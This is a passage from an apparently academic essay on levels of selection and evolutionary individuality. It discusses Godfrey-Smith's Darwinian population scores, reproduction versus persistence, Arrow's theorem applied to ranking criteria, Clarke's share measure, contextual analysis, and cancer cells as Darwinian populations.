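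This largely answers the complaint about the missing effect, because the tree's health is part of the environment in which selection acts on the ants. But it also means that a low score for a whole is not evidence that the whole is poorly adapted. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection can build an adapted unit without acting on a population of such units. He still holds that it is a mistake to call something a unit of selection if it does not reproduce.

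He also describes how the pair could become a Darwinian individual. The ants might begin to find and protect their tree's seedlings, recognizing them by smell. When a seedling grew large enough, an offshoot of the old colony would move in. If the ants and the tree eventually became unable to reproduce without each other, the pair would have offspring pairs, and its later traits would have direct origin explanations. Some ants already herd aphids for food and groom the aphids' eggs, which makes this scenario more plausible.

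Godfrey-Smith expects that a fused pair would evolve more complex adaptations than the present partnership. One reason is that the partners' interests now conflict. At one study site, the ant *Crematogaster nigriceps* effectively sterilizes its acacia by removing nearly all the side buds except those at swollen thorns. If a colony's descendants could live only in that tree's seedlings, sterilizing the tree would deprive them of homes.

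Other partners have already fused. Mitochondria are the familiar case, and lichens are a less clear one. Aphids pass *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside them, from one generation to the next. The bacteria make amino acids that the aphids' diet lacks, and neither partner can now replace the other.

### Persistence instead of offspring

Other philosophers reject the requirement of reproduction. Frédéric Bouchard argues that fitness consists in lasting, and that having offspring is only one way to last. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, recounts Bouchard's main example, the quaking aspen. A grove can survive for thousands of years by sending up new trunks from its roots, and some trunks do better than others. Bouchard concludes that selection can change the grove even though it has no offspring.

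Papale replies that this example does involve reproduction. If new trunks inherit the peculiarities of the trunks that produced them, the trunks are reproducing, as Godfrey-Smith said of strawberry plants that spread by runners. If the trunks differed only in how long they lasted, the grove would eventually die, probably before it had accumulated many improvements.

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses computer models to show that selection can act on things with neither reproduction nor heredity. To illustrate, suppose there are 500 fragile objects, half of which survive each year, and 500 tough ones, 90% of which survive. After five years, about 16 fragile objects and 295 tough ones remain, so the tough share has risen from 50% to 95%. After fifty years, about three objects remain, probably all tough.

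Persistence can therefore support a distribution explanation, but it supports an origin explanation poorly, because a useful variant that only persists never becomes more numerous. Bourrat agrees that complex adaptation needs some form of reproduction, but argues that reproduction could itself arise among survivors. A mutation that let one object produce others would achieve little unless the new objects inherited the ability, in which case it could spread and keep the population from dying out.

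Godfrey-Smith also allowed that a lasting group can turn into a new kind of group, though he thought persistence had a weaker link to novelty than reproduction does. Dennett complains that he gives no grounds for this comparison. Dennett suggests that before life began, some chemical cycles and primitive membranes lasted longer or grew larger than others, which could have made improbable combinations more likely. The arithmetic of the survivors gives some of the missing grounds, but it does not cover things that grow.

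The most ambitious use of persistence concerns the whole Earth. James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings form feedback loops that keep conditions on Earth stable. Most Darwinians rejected it because the Earth has no offspring. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) proposes counting differential persistence as a form of selection and identifies the living part of Gaia with a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. Every known living thing descends from the last universal common ancestor, a single cell or population of cells. The lines of other cells that lived at the same time have died out.

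Doolittle compares clades to clones of bacteria in a vessel that holds the density of growing cells constant. Suppose a mutation causes a cell's descendants to vary in the temperature at which they grow best. While the temperature stays constant, many of these descendants grow poorly, so selection among cells opposes the mutation. If the temperature fluctuates, the varied clone may outlast the uniform clones. Doolittle argues that the surviving clade may likewise owe its success to its many species, its wide distribution and its members' ability to exchange genes.

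Doolittle's proposal seems a reasonable explanation of why one clade survived and others did not. It explains much less well how complex feedback loops arose, because selection among clades can only keep or remove what evolved inside them through the reproduction of cells. Gaia also has no competitors now. Doolittle answers that smaller clades still compete inside the large one, but he leaves open whether their spread counts as reproduction. If it does, his proposal depends on reproduction one level down. A single trained neural network, which can also persist without offspring, raises a similar question about selection without competitors.

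### Making a new generation without parents

A different proposal keeps new generations but drops the links between individual parents and offspring. Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, argues that reproduction matters only because it supplies a population with new members, which he calls generation, and carries forward changes in the mix of variants, which he calls memory. He concludes that selection can occur without reproduction if something else can do both.

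His thought experiment involves bacteria that cannot divide. A researcher synthesizes a batch of resistant and vulnerable cells, adds a toxin and counts the survivors of each type. The researcher enters their proportions in a spreadsheet, then synthesizes a new batch to match. Suppose half the first batch is resistant, and each time 80% of resistant cells survive but only 40% of vulnerable ones. The resistant share rises to 67% in the second batch, 80% in the third and 89% in the fourth. No cell in a new batch has a parent, because the spreadsheet combines the contributions of all the survivors.

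Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reply that artificial synthesis breaks the evolutionary link between batches. They add that the researcher does all the work, so crediting the bacteria with the ability to evolve is like praising a swimmer whose limbs other people move underwater. Neither point is decisive for someone who accepts Godfrey-Smith's view of reproduction, because he counts viruses as scaffolded reproducers even though cells copy them, and he accepted that Hal, whose DNA a laboratory built from a computer file, was his parents' offspring.

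A better reply is that the experiment, as described, only remakes variants the researcher already had. For something new to evolve, a synthesis error would have to produce a better cell, and the researcher would have to record its design and make more like it. That cell would then be the parent of all the copies, in the sense that applies to viruses, so the process would include the parentage that an origin explanation needs.

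Charbonneau's natural examples have similar problems. Some fish release steroids into the water, and the total concentration affects the sex of the next generation, so the water carries information about the population without linking any one fish to another. Zhang and Li point out that a surplus of one sex leads to fewer of that sex in the next generation, which hardly counts as memory of the earlier ratio. Each fish also inherits its response to steroids from its own parents. Charbonneau also cites prions because the cell, rather than an older prion, makes the protein. Zhang and Li answer that the older prion still gives the new one its shape and so acts as its parent.

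Papale develops the idea into an alternative to Lewontin's conditions. He holds that differences in fitness and memory are enough for minimal selection, and that adaptation also requires regeneration, any process that maintains or increases the population's size. His best example is the holobiont, an animal or plant together with all its microbes. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, young hosts pick up microbes at random from a common pool. The microbes multiply, and hosts with more beneficial microbes leave more offspring. All the hosts and microbes then return to separate pools, and the cycle repeats. Each new holobiont has microbes from many old ones, yet the share of holobionts with many beneficial microbes rises.

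Zhang and Li accept that new holobionts arise in the model without holobiont parents, but deny that the model shows complex adaptation. In the simple version, the hosts are genetically identical to one another, and so are the microbes, so holobionts differ only in how many microbes they carry. For a complex adaptation to evolve, particular host and microbial genes would have to stay together while both improved, but random mixing separates them. A mutation that kills a host also does much less harm to microbes that can live elsewhere. This is a strong reply, and Godfrey-Smith could add that the hosts and the microbes each reproduce, so co-evolution could explain this case too.

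Their complaint that Papale's account is too strict is less convincing. He defines memory as similarity between successive states of a population. If half the members are black and have three offspring each, and half are white and have one each, the black share rises from 50% to 75%. The two states differ greatly, so memory is weak, although selection is clearly occurring. Papale could repair the definition by comparing the new generation with what each type contributed to it, instead of with the old proportions.

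Doolittle defends a related view under the slogan "It's the song, not the singer(s)". The song is a process that recurs, such as the cycling of nitrogen through soil, air and living things, and the singers are the organisms that carry out its steps. The continuing process creates opportunities for organisms that can carry out those steps, which helps it recur. Godfrey-Smith holds that the more parents something has, the less clear its parentage becomes, which weakens the alternative of treating an ecological community as the offspring of all the communities its members came from. If a community's trait is the average of the traits of *n* unrelated parents, the regression slope of offspring on any one parent is 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two parents and 0.01 for a hundred.

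Doolittle accepts that the singers reproduce, so Godfrey-Smith can explain the song as he explains the acacia and its ants. Doolittle and Godfrey-Smith still disagree about whether selection also acts on the song. Doolittle says one can either add persistence to Lewontin's conditions or adopt Hull's replicators and interactors, and he thinks evolutionary theory permits several formulations. We can therefore choose what to call selection, but not which organisms reproduce or which processes recur.

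### Whose population is it?

Treating ants and acacias as two populations assumes that a biologist can tell where each one ends, which Stencel (2016) doubts in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*. The bacteria in one cat's gut affect that cat's fitness but not its neighbour's, while the two cats affect each other's fitness. These connections form overlapping networks, like those among Godfrey-Smith's individuals on a grid, and they change as animals age, move or fall ill.

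Stencel therefore starts from a single reproducer and defines its Darwinian population as all the reproducers that affect its survival and reproduction, whatever their species. If chimpanzees and cats both depended on the same scarce bananas, each banana a cat ate would reduce some chimpanzee's chance of reproducing. A virus similarly competes with its host when it uses nutrients that the host could have used to produce offspring.

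Asking whether the virus is fitter than the cat would still make no sense, because two offspring may be a success for a cat while a thousand would be a failure for a virus. Stencel concludes that selection can act where fitnesses are not comparable. In his view, Godfrey-Smith's separate populations of ants and acacias are really groups whose members have comparable fitness. He keeps the division as a useful simplification for studying which individuals are better adapted.

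This brings back some choice, because a biologist must decide which reproducer to start from and how weak an effect to ignore. Once the biologist has decided, the facts determine which other reproducers belong to the population. "Population" then works like "neighbour", since who counts as a neighbour depends on whose neighbours one means but is not a matter of convention.

The argument suits viruses better than acacia ants. For Stencel, whether there is a struggle for existence depends on α, competition for reproduction. An ant colony that guards an acacia usually raises the tree's success, and an acacia seedling does not take a place that an ant colony could have filled. Stencel includes helpers in a reproducer's population, but α gives Godfrey-Smith a good reason, independent of convenience, to put ants and acacias in separate populations.

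### Parts that can leave and parts that cannot

Stencel (2026) later proposed a classification in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* that starts from common interest rather than offspring. Parts of a system share a common interest if anything that raises or lowers the inclusive fitness of some parts does the same for the rest. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of its relatives. Stencel then asks whether the parts can withdraw.

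If no part of a system can leave and live alone or join another system, the parts have a common interest by necessity. A cat's nerve cell cannot live alone or join another cat, so it can succeed only if the cat does. If some parts can leave and live alone or join another system, the common interest is by contingency. The bacterium *Bacteroides fragilis* helps a mouse's immune system to mature and cannot multiply outside a host. But it can survive in air for two or three days, long enough to reach another mouse. Acacia ants also seem to have a common interest by contingency, since one colony can replace another.

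Either kind of common interest can change. If the gut wall is damaged, *B. fragilis* can escape into the body and cause abscesses, which usually harms both partners. The cells of a contagious facial cancer in Tasmanian devils have regained the ability to move between bodies and no longer share an interest with their host. *Buchnera* changed in the opposite direction when it became inseparable from aphids. Oaks fall between the two kinds because cells from many parts of the tree can grow into a new tree, but an oak leaf usually can't.

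Stencel argues that systems with a common interest by necessity are always units of selection, because their parts survive or perish together. Systems with a common interest by contingency are units of selection only when conditions keep their parts from moving, so a holobiont could be one in an isolated population and stop being one when its microbes began to spread between hosts. A sterile worker ant is a problem for the first claim. Its cells cannot leave, and they all benefit when the ant helps its relatives, but the ant has no offspring, so it is not a unit of selection by Godfrey-Smith's standard.

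Whether a part can leave is a biological fact that an experimenter could test by moving it. But biologists choose how to classify intermediate cases such as the oak, over what period to judge them, and how to measure common interest. Stencel acknowledges that measuring common interest by persistence, or by the balance of cooperation and conflict, would probably lead to different conclusions.

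## Whether the scores can rank levels

Godfrey-Smith's scheme also depends on a choice of measure, because one candidate may score higher than another on some features and lower on the rest. Suppose three collectives have the following scores for bottleneck (B), reproductive specialization (G) and integration (I).

| Collective | B | G | I | Mean with equal weights | Mean with G counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
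| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.475 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

### Dominance, weights and scales

One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. Z dominates X and Y because it scores higher than both on every feature, so it ranks above them however the features are weighted. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so the scores give only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked.

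Ranking X against Y requires weights, which the scheme doesn't provide. X ranks higher if all three scores count equally, but the order reverses if G counts more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others.

Even with equal weights, a biologist still has to choose a scale. Suppose B is the share of variance that lies between bodies rather than within them. A biologist could just as reasonably use the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. X would still have the higher B, but its score would rise only from 0.9 to 0.95, while Y's would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. The equally weighted means would then be 0.58 for X and 0.60 for Y, so Y would rank higher.

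Dominance avoids these choices because it uses only the order of the candidates on each score. The eight collectives that Godfrey-Smith placed in his cube, from the buffalo herd to the human, form 28 pairs, and dominance ranks 24 of them. It does not rank *Gonium* against the slime mould or the aspen ramet, or *Volvox* against the aspen ramet or the oak. But each score takes only three values, which produces many ties. Finer scores could break some of these ties in opposite directions and leave more pairs unranked.

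Comparing different levels is harder. B, G and I apply only to collective reproducers, so we cannot use them to rank a gene against an organism. The population scores cover both, but a higher H is not always better. An ant's cells have a slightly higher H than the ants do, so the ants do not strictly dominate their own cells. Ranking the ants higher seems right, but it requires deciding that the cells' advantage in H matters less than their disadvantages.

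### Criteria as voters

Philosophers of science meet the same problem when they compare theories. Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) starts from Thomas Kuhn's argument that two scientists can agree on the criteria for a good theory, such as accuracy and simplicity, and still choose different theories because they weight the criteria differently. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, so he can apply a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

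Majority rule can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose P scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on B, G and I, Q scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and R scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. P beats Q on B and I, Q beats R on B and G, and R beats P on G and I. Each candidate therefore loses to another by two scores to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the discovery of such cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described them in 1785.

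Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. If there are at least three candidates and a rule uses only the order in which each voter puts them, it cannot meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking for every possible combination of votes.
- It ranks one candidate above another if every voter does.
- Its ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.
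- No single voter always gets their way.

A biologist could give up the last condition by ranking collectives on G and using B and I only to break ties. But then the slightest advantage in G would outweigh any disadvantage in B and I.

One objection is that criteria, unlike voters, have fixed rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued this about moral values, and concluded that a rule for combining them does not have to handle every imaginable combination of rankings. An oak's biology similarly fixes its bottleneck. However, Morreau has proved a variant of Arrow's theorem that requires only a sufficiently varied set of cases. A scheme meant to cover everything from slime moulds to bee colonies will include quite varied cases, so the objection may not help much.

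The economist Amartya Sen proposed a better escape, which is to use more information than the order of the candidates. The sizes of the differences on each criterion help only if they can be compared in some way with differences on other criteria. Okasha points out that a limited comparison is possible if every criterion has a true zero, because percentage changes are then meaningful. One rule that works in this case is to multiply the scores. This gives X 0.108 and Y 0.150, so Y wins, although X won when the scores were added with equal weights.

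Multiplying the scores makes sense when the lack of one feature makes the others useless, as with heredity and variation. It works badly for B, G and I. *Gonium* has a one-cell bottleneck but a G of 0, so its product would be 0, the same as a buffalo herd's.

Godfrey-Smith is content with ratings of high, intermediate and low, which offer another way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking candidates by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. But oaks, *Volvox* colonies and humans all have a median of 1 in the cube, so they tie, even though humans score at least as high as the other two on every criterion and higher than each on one. The method also assumes that "high" means the same for every criterion, and it is hard to say what would make a bottleneck exactly as high as a germ line. If the standards for a grade can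 differ freely between criteria, a result much like Arrow's applies again.

Okasha concludes that richer information replaces Arrow's problem with Kuhn's, because many acceptable rules remain and there is no obvious way to choose among them. Convention therefore re-enters Godfrey-Smith's scheme when the scores are combined into a ranking. Each score can be a matter of fact, and so can the claim that Z dominates X, but whether X outranks Y depends on weights, a scale and a rule for combining scores that biologists have not supplied.

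### Doing without a ranking

Godfrey-Smith can accept this conclusion because he uses the scores to explain what a population can do. X and Y have different weaknesses. Most parts of X can found new collectives, so a part can benefit from competing with its neighbours. Y begins each generation from a wider bottleneck, so its parts are likely to differ from the start. An overall rank would hide this difference without explaining anything more.

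Godfrey-Smith also does not need to single out one level. Ants and ant colonies could both score high, and selection could then produce adaptations in both. A biologist who insisted on ranking them would be assuming that only one level can matter, which Lewontin's conditions do not imply.

This is a good defence when the aim is to understand a particular population, but it is less helpful to biologists who want to compare many lineages. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, reports that estimates of how many times multicellular life evolved range from 7 to 25. Some researchers count any cluster of cells that stick together, while others require at least eight types of cell, or networks of genes that regulate one another. Clarke accepts that studying such features separately is sometimes right, but argues that comparisons across lineages need a single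 measure.

### One quantity in place of the list

Clarke bases her measure on what happens when independent organisms evolve into parts of a larger one. Selection among the parts should weaken and selection among the wholes should strengthen, until only selection among the wholes remains. She therefore measures the proportion of selection that acts at the higher level:

share = |between-group selection| / (|within-group selection| + |between-group selection|)

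The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. Without them, the share would be undefined whenever selection at one level exactly cancelled selection at the other. A share of 0 means all selection is among the parts, and a share of 1 means it is all among the wholes.

Clarke defines an evolutionary individual as a collection of living parts with some capacity to respond to selection between such collections. She does not define individuality as this share, because if every organism in a population happened to leave the same number of offspring in one generation, there would be no selection, but the organisms would still be individuals. She also rejects definitions based on past selection, because a unit that selection shaped in the past may no longer be able to respond to it. The measured share is evidence of the capacity to respond, just as an animal's actual number of offspring is evidence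 of its expected fitness. Repeated measurements strengthen the evidence.

The capacity must come from one of two kinds of what Clarke calls individuating mechanisms. Policing mechanisms reduce the scope for selection among the parts. Bottlenecks and germ lines do this, and so do honeybee workers when they eat one another's eggs, since a worker then gains nothing by laying. Demarcation mechanisms increase the heritable differences between wholes, as sexual reproduction does by creating new combinations of genes. Clarke's list is open-ended, so a bottleneck and a germ line are only two of many ways to gain the capacity. Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, always scores these two features, as B and G.

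A mule shows that the mechanisms are not sufficient. It starts as one cell, has a separate germ line and is as well integrated as a horse, but it almost never has offspring. Clarke concludes that its mechanisms do not give it the capacity. Godfrey-Smith would probably agree that mules are not a Darwinian population, since his scores measure how things reproduce and mules hardly reproduce.

Clarke's account suggests weighting each feature by how much it adds to the capacity. But it also suggests that no fixed set of weights could be right. A germ line adds less when a one-cell bottleneck has already made a body's cells nearly uniform than when the body grows from many varied cells. How much G adds therefore depends on B, and a weighted average cannot represent this.

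Biologists also have a choice of thresholds. Some treat half of selection acting at a level as an important threshold, because altruism is secure only when selection between groups is stronger than selection within them. Others call something an individual only if nearly all selection acts at its level. Clarke prefers to treat individuality as a matter of degree, but allows that both thresholds can be useful. There is a biological reason to care about one half, but reserving the word "individual" for whatever lies above it is a convention.

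The share also depends on the trait a biologist measures. Clarke thinks this often matters little, because a germ line prevents lasting fitness differences among body cells whatever causes them. But an individual's boundary can depend on which mechanism is used to define it. The human immune system tolerates some gut bacteria that a baby acquires from its mother at birth, while the one-cell bottleneck excludes them. Clarke counts something as part of an individual if at least one mechanism gives it some capacity to be selected along with the rest. Partnerships between species are also difficult, because biologists do not usually compare the fitness of an acacia with that of an ant. For these cases she suggests measuring how closely the partners' fitnesses rise and fall together.

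Clarke's measure, a single share, shows how selection is divided between levels, but unlike Godfrey-Smith's scores, it does not show how much selection can achieve at either. Changes of +0.1 between groups and −0.1 within them give a share of 0.5, and so do changes of +0.001 and −0.001, although selection is a hundred times stronger in the first case. One level's share can also rise only if the other's falls, so ants and colonies could never both have a high share.

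### Contextual analysis

Clarke calculates the share with Price's equation but admits that many people distrust it, and her own example shows why. In it, tall giraffes have more offspring than short ones because they can reach more leaves. The giraffes live mixed together, but a biologist sorts them on paper into a tall group and a short group. Height doesn't vary within either group, so by Price's equation, all the selection is between the groups and their share is 1.

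Clarke responds by counting a difference between groups only if an individuating mechanism maintains it. If a hormone made giraffes stay together in herds, and predators chose which herd to attack by its average height, she would accept that selection acts on herds. Other biologists change the calculation instead. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compares Price's method with contextual analysis, which separates the effect of an individual's own trait from the effect of the group it lives in. It does so by fitting a formula to individual fitness:

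*w* = *a* + *b*₁*z* + *b*₂*Z*

Here *z* is the individual's trait, *Z* is the average trait in its group and *a* is a constant. The number *b*₁ shows how much an individual's own trait matters when the group average stays the same, and *b*₂ shows how much the group average matters when the individual's trait stays the same. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, derives the resulting division of the total change. With *w̄* as mean fitness, it is

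*b*₁Var(*z*) / *w̄* + *b*₂Var(*Z*) / *w̄*

In the population of paired altruists, let *z* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish individual, so that *Z* is 1, 0.5 or 0. The formula *w* = 10 − 6*z* + 10*Z* then gives the correct number of offspring in all four cases (14, 9, 15 and 10). The variance of *z* is 0.25, the variance of *Z* is 0.2 and mean fitness is 12. The individual's own trait therefore contributes −6 × 0.25 / 12 = −0.125, and the group contributes 10 × 0.2 / 12 = +0.167.

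The figure is −6, although altruism reduces an individual's own offspring by only 1, because it compares altruists and selfish individuals with the same group average, and only mixed pairs contain both types. In a mixed pair, the selfish member does not lose that 1 offspring and gains 5 from its partner's altruism, a difference of 6. A related method, the neighbour approach, uses the partner's trait instead of the pair's average. Its formula here is *w* = 10 − *z* + 5*y*, where *y* is 1 if the partner is an altruist and 0 if not.

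| Method | Group or partner | Individual | Total | Share for group or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price's equation | +0.067 | −0.025 | +0.042 | 0.73 |
| Contextual analysis | +0.167 | −0.125 | +0.042 | 0.57 |
| Neighbour approach | +0.063 | −0.021 | +0.042 | 0.75 |

Clarke invites critics of Price's equation to substitute the measure they prefer, but doing so can reverse a ranking. Suppose fast runners have 12 offspring and slow runners 10, whoever their partners are, and that they pair in the same pattern as the altruists. Price's equation gives the pairs of runners a share of 0.8, above the altruists' 0.73, but contextual analysis gives them 0, below the altruists' 0.57. Clarke would reject the share of 0.8 unless some mechanism kept similar runners together. By the same rule, before accepting any of the shares in the table, she would need to know why altruists pair with altruists,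 which the offspring numbers don't show.

Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "group selection". In Price's equation, it means that some groups have more offspring than others, while in contextual analysis it means that an individual's fitness depends on its group. The figures of +0.067 and +0.167 measure different things, so both can be correct.

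Contextual analysis also has awkward cases. Suppose every animal passes on 12 gene copies, and in animals with one A and one B, the A variant accounts for 8 of the 12. All the animals are equally fit, so Price's equation gives no selection between them. But an A passes on 8 copies when paired with a B and only 6 when paired with another A, so its success depends on its partner. If half the genes are A and mating is random, contextual analysis assigns +0.167 to the genes and −0.083 to the animals. Many biologists find it odd to report selection between animals that all have the same fitness. *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* argues that neither method, nor the neighbour approach, divides the causes correctly in such cases.

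The method also gives no result when all the members of each group are alike. An individual's trait then always equals its group's average, so the formula cannot separate the effects of the two. This is a serious gap in a theory of individuality, because a one-cell bottleneck produces such groups.

Shelton and Michod fill the gap by estimating each member's counterfactual fitness, meaning how well it would do alone. Suppose no pair mixes altruists with non-altruists, and an altruist living alone would still lose one offspring. The altruists' share of the population rises by 0.083. Selection on solitary individuals would have changed it by −0.021, so living in pairs accounts for the remaining +0.104. In Price's equation, the whole 0.083 counts as selection between pairs, and the offspring an altruist would lose alone are not counted separately.

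They developed this method for *Volvox* and its relatives. In their model, a cell that lives alone does best by putting a moderate amount of its resources into growth, because faster growth raises its risk of death. Larger colonies protect their cells, so the best amount changes. As the cells adapt to life in a colony, their counterfactual fitness falls while the colony's fitness can rise. This decline is another measure of how far a group has become an individual, and it doesn't require competition among the group's cells.

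### Which parts of the division are factual

A case that Krupp takes from Okasha shows the limits of all such calculations. Animals with two A variants pass on 16 gene copies, those with one A and one B pass on 12, and those with two B's pass on 8. Each A passes on 8 copies and each B passes on 4, whatever the other gene is, so contextual analysis attributes all the selection to the genes. But the same numbers could result from two processes, if A cheats B when they share an animal and also makes the animal more fertile. In a mixed animal, A would then gain from cheating exactly what it loses by having only one A in the animal instead of two.

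The same numbers would describe pairs of runners in which each fast runner has 8 offspring and each slow one has 4. Differences between pairs of runners are only a by-product of differences between individuals, whereas the animals' fertility affects how many genes they pass on. No method that uses only traits and numbers of offspring can tell the two cases apart, but an experiment could. If a biologist stopped A from cheating, each gene in a mixed animal would pass on 6 copies, but there is no cheating to stop among the runners. Krupp concludes that biologists must use what they know about causes to choose a method, and that each trait has a proper level of selection.

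Bourrat similarly argues in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* that Lewontin's three conditions alone, or Price's equation alone, leave the level of selection to convention. He imagines zebras that have one offspring for every stripe. Groups with more stripes per zebra then produce more offspring groups, which also tend to have more stripes, so the groups meet Lewontin's conditions. The cells in the zebras meet them too, and so would half-zebras if we chose to count them as units.

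To find the genuine levels, Bourrat looks for wholes whose properties are not aggregative, an idea he adapts from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Roughly, a property is aggregative if rearranging or exchanging the parts leaves it unchanged. The weight of a heap of stones is aggregative, unlike a clock's ability to keep time. According to Macquarie University's *Dr Pierrick Bourrat's New Book*, he also denies that scientific practice alone can identify the right units.

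The result of this test depends on the facts and on which property we choose to examine. Two mixed pairs, each with one altruist and one selfish individual, have 48 offspring in total. If the four regroup into one altruistic pair and one selfish pair, they still have 48. Total output is therefore aggregative in the rough sense above, but the success of altruism is not, since the two altruists have 18 offspring in mixed pairs and 28 when they are together. A realist needs to explain why one of these properties matters more for deciding whether pairs are units of selection.

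Bourrat later argued in *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (2024) that selection at one level cannot be independent of selection at another in a strong sense, though he defended a weaker sense of independence. The altruists illustrate the problem, because the figures of +0.167 and −0.125 both come from counting the offspring of the same individuals and so do not measure two forces acting on separate things.

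How many offspring each altruist has, who its partner is and how much the partner helps are matters of fact. Once a biologist has chosen one of the two meanings of group selection, the size of group selection in this population is also a fact. But dividing the effects between the individual and the pair is unusually easy here, because an altruistic partner adds 5 offspring whether it helps an altruist or a selfish individual. If it added 7 for an altruist and 3 for a selfish individual, part of the benefit would come from the combination of the two partners. Even after measuring that joint effect exactly, a biologist would have to choose how much of it to credit to the individual and how much to the pair.

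## Whether higher scores go with more adaptation

Godfrey-Smith's scores would be useful even without a ranking if they helped predict which populations evolve complex adaptations. Testing this requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on the scores. *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (Germain 2012) suggests one, which counts an adaptation as complex if it consists of several changes that accumulated through repeated rounds of selection.

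His example is the threespine stickleback, a sea fish that moved into fresh water when the glaciers retreated. Sea populations have up to 36 bony plates on each side, and freshwater populations have very few. Variants at four places in the genome affect the number of plates, and one of these places accounts for up to 75% of the variation. A fish is very unlikely to acquire all four changes by chance. But selection can spread each change as it arises, so that the next one appears in fish that already have the earlier ones, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of the eye.

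### Cancer cells

Godfrey-Smith regards cancer as a reversal of the process by which bodies suppressed competition among their cells. Germain scored cancer cells against healthy ones to see how complete the reversal is. His ratings include G (reproductive specialization) and I (integration), which describe the body or tumour that the cells make up, so a high value of either means that the cells themselves are less Darwinian.

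| Score | Healthy body cells | Myeloid leukaemia | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Very high | High | Moderate |
| V | Low | Moderate | High |
| C | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| S | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| G | High | High | Low |
| I | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Cancer cells mutate often, which raises V and lowers H. The least stable tumours tend to be the most aggressive, which suggests that cancer cells are not close to an error catastrophe. The score for I is moderate because tumour cells still depend on one another. For example, a cell that makes new blood vessels grow also feeds its neighbours, so it gains little advantage over the cells it competes with.

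Myeloid leukaemia and melanoma differ most in G. In some cancers, a few stem cells maintain the tumour. They divide rarely, and each division usually produces one copy of the stem cell and one cell whose descendants multiply quickly but soon die out. A useful mutation in a short-lived line disappears with it, and the stem cells are too few and divide too slowly to evolve much. Myeloid leukaemia fits this pattern well, but melanoma probably does not.

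S stays below its maximum because a cancer cell's fate still depends on its surroundings. Some cancer cells stop behaving like cancer after researchers inject them into an embryo. Researchers have also made cells multiply abnormally by altering only neighboring cells.

Germain concludes that cancer cells are a minimal Darwinian population but not a paradigm one, so they should lack complex adaptations. The main candidates for such adaptations seem to support him. Over half of all tumours have a mutation in the gene for p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them die. Losing p53 greatly benefits a cell, but a single mutation is often enough to disable it, because the faulty protein interferes with the protein from the cell's other copy of the gene. Some tumours hide from the immune system by losing the surface molecules that display their contents to it. A continuing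 arms race with the immune system should make tumours shrink and regrow, but solid tumours usually grow without shrinking. Resistance to a drug often requires only the loss of the drug's target, or the reactivation of pumps that some healthy cells use to expel chemicals.

Germain admits that this result depends on how finely one divides traits. Losing p53 and hiding from the immune system could count as two simple adaptations or as two steps in a single adaptation to the body's controls. He accepts that resistance to several drugs can be cumulative, but contrasts it with the stickleback's plates. Each stickleback variant reduces the plates whenever it arises, but resistance to a fourth drug gives no advantage until a doctor prescribes that drug. Selection therefore does less to assemble the combination of resistances.

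### What tumour sequencing adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that large sequencing projects record the mutations in each type of cancer and how its cell lines evolve. Researchers can use these data to reconstruct a tumour's family tree. Germain accepts that these trees show selection, with some cell lines spreading while others die out.

Another method compares mutations that alter proteins with mutations that do not. A surplus of protein-altering mutations suggests that selection favoured some of them, and a shortage suggests that it removed some. In *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (2017), Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues applied this method to 7,664 tumours. They estimated that selection had favoured about four mutations in the protein-coding DNA of an average tumour and had removed fewer than one.

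The first figure counts partly against Germain, because four favoured mutations in one tumour are an accumulation, even if each affects a different trait. The second figure supports him, because a population can keep a complex adaptation for long only if selection removes the mutations that damage it, and selection in tumours hardly does so.

*The evolution of failure*, a reply to Germain, argues that whether cancer is a paradigm case depends on the scale of analysis and the details of the supposed selection. The timescale matters, as it did for an ant's cells, because even a successful line of cancer cells almost always dies with the patient. Andy Gardner, and separately Max Shpak and Jie Lu, deny that cancer is a true case of selection at several levels. *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2024) calls their arguments powerful but argues that we can still see cancer as a conflict between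 cells and organisms by connecting it with the origin of multicellular life.

Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, question whether selection favours the first steps towards cancer. Many of the gene networks that drive cell division also restrain it, so a single cancer-promoting mutation may give a cell no advantage. They acknowledge evidence that selection favours such mutations in normal tissue, and think the truth is somewhere between the two views.

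Cancer is a weak test of the scheme. Melanoma is closer to a paradigm case than myeloid leukaemia, and Germain thinks cancers like melanoma are more likely to develop through cumulative selection, as the scheme suggests. But he uses the stem-cell model both to give leukaemia a high G and to explain its traits without cumulative selection, so the score and the outcome are not independent. Tumours also evolve for decades at most, and even a paradigm population might accumulate little adaptation in that time.

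### Yeast that stays together and yeast that comes together

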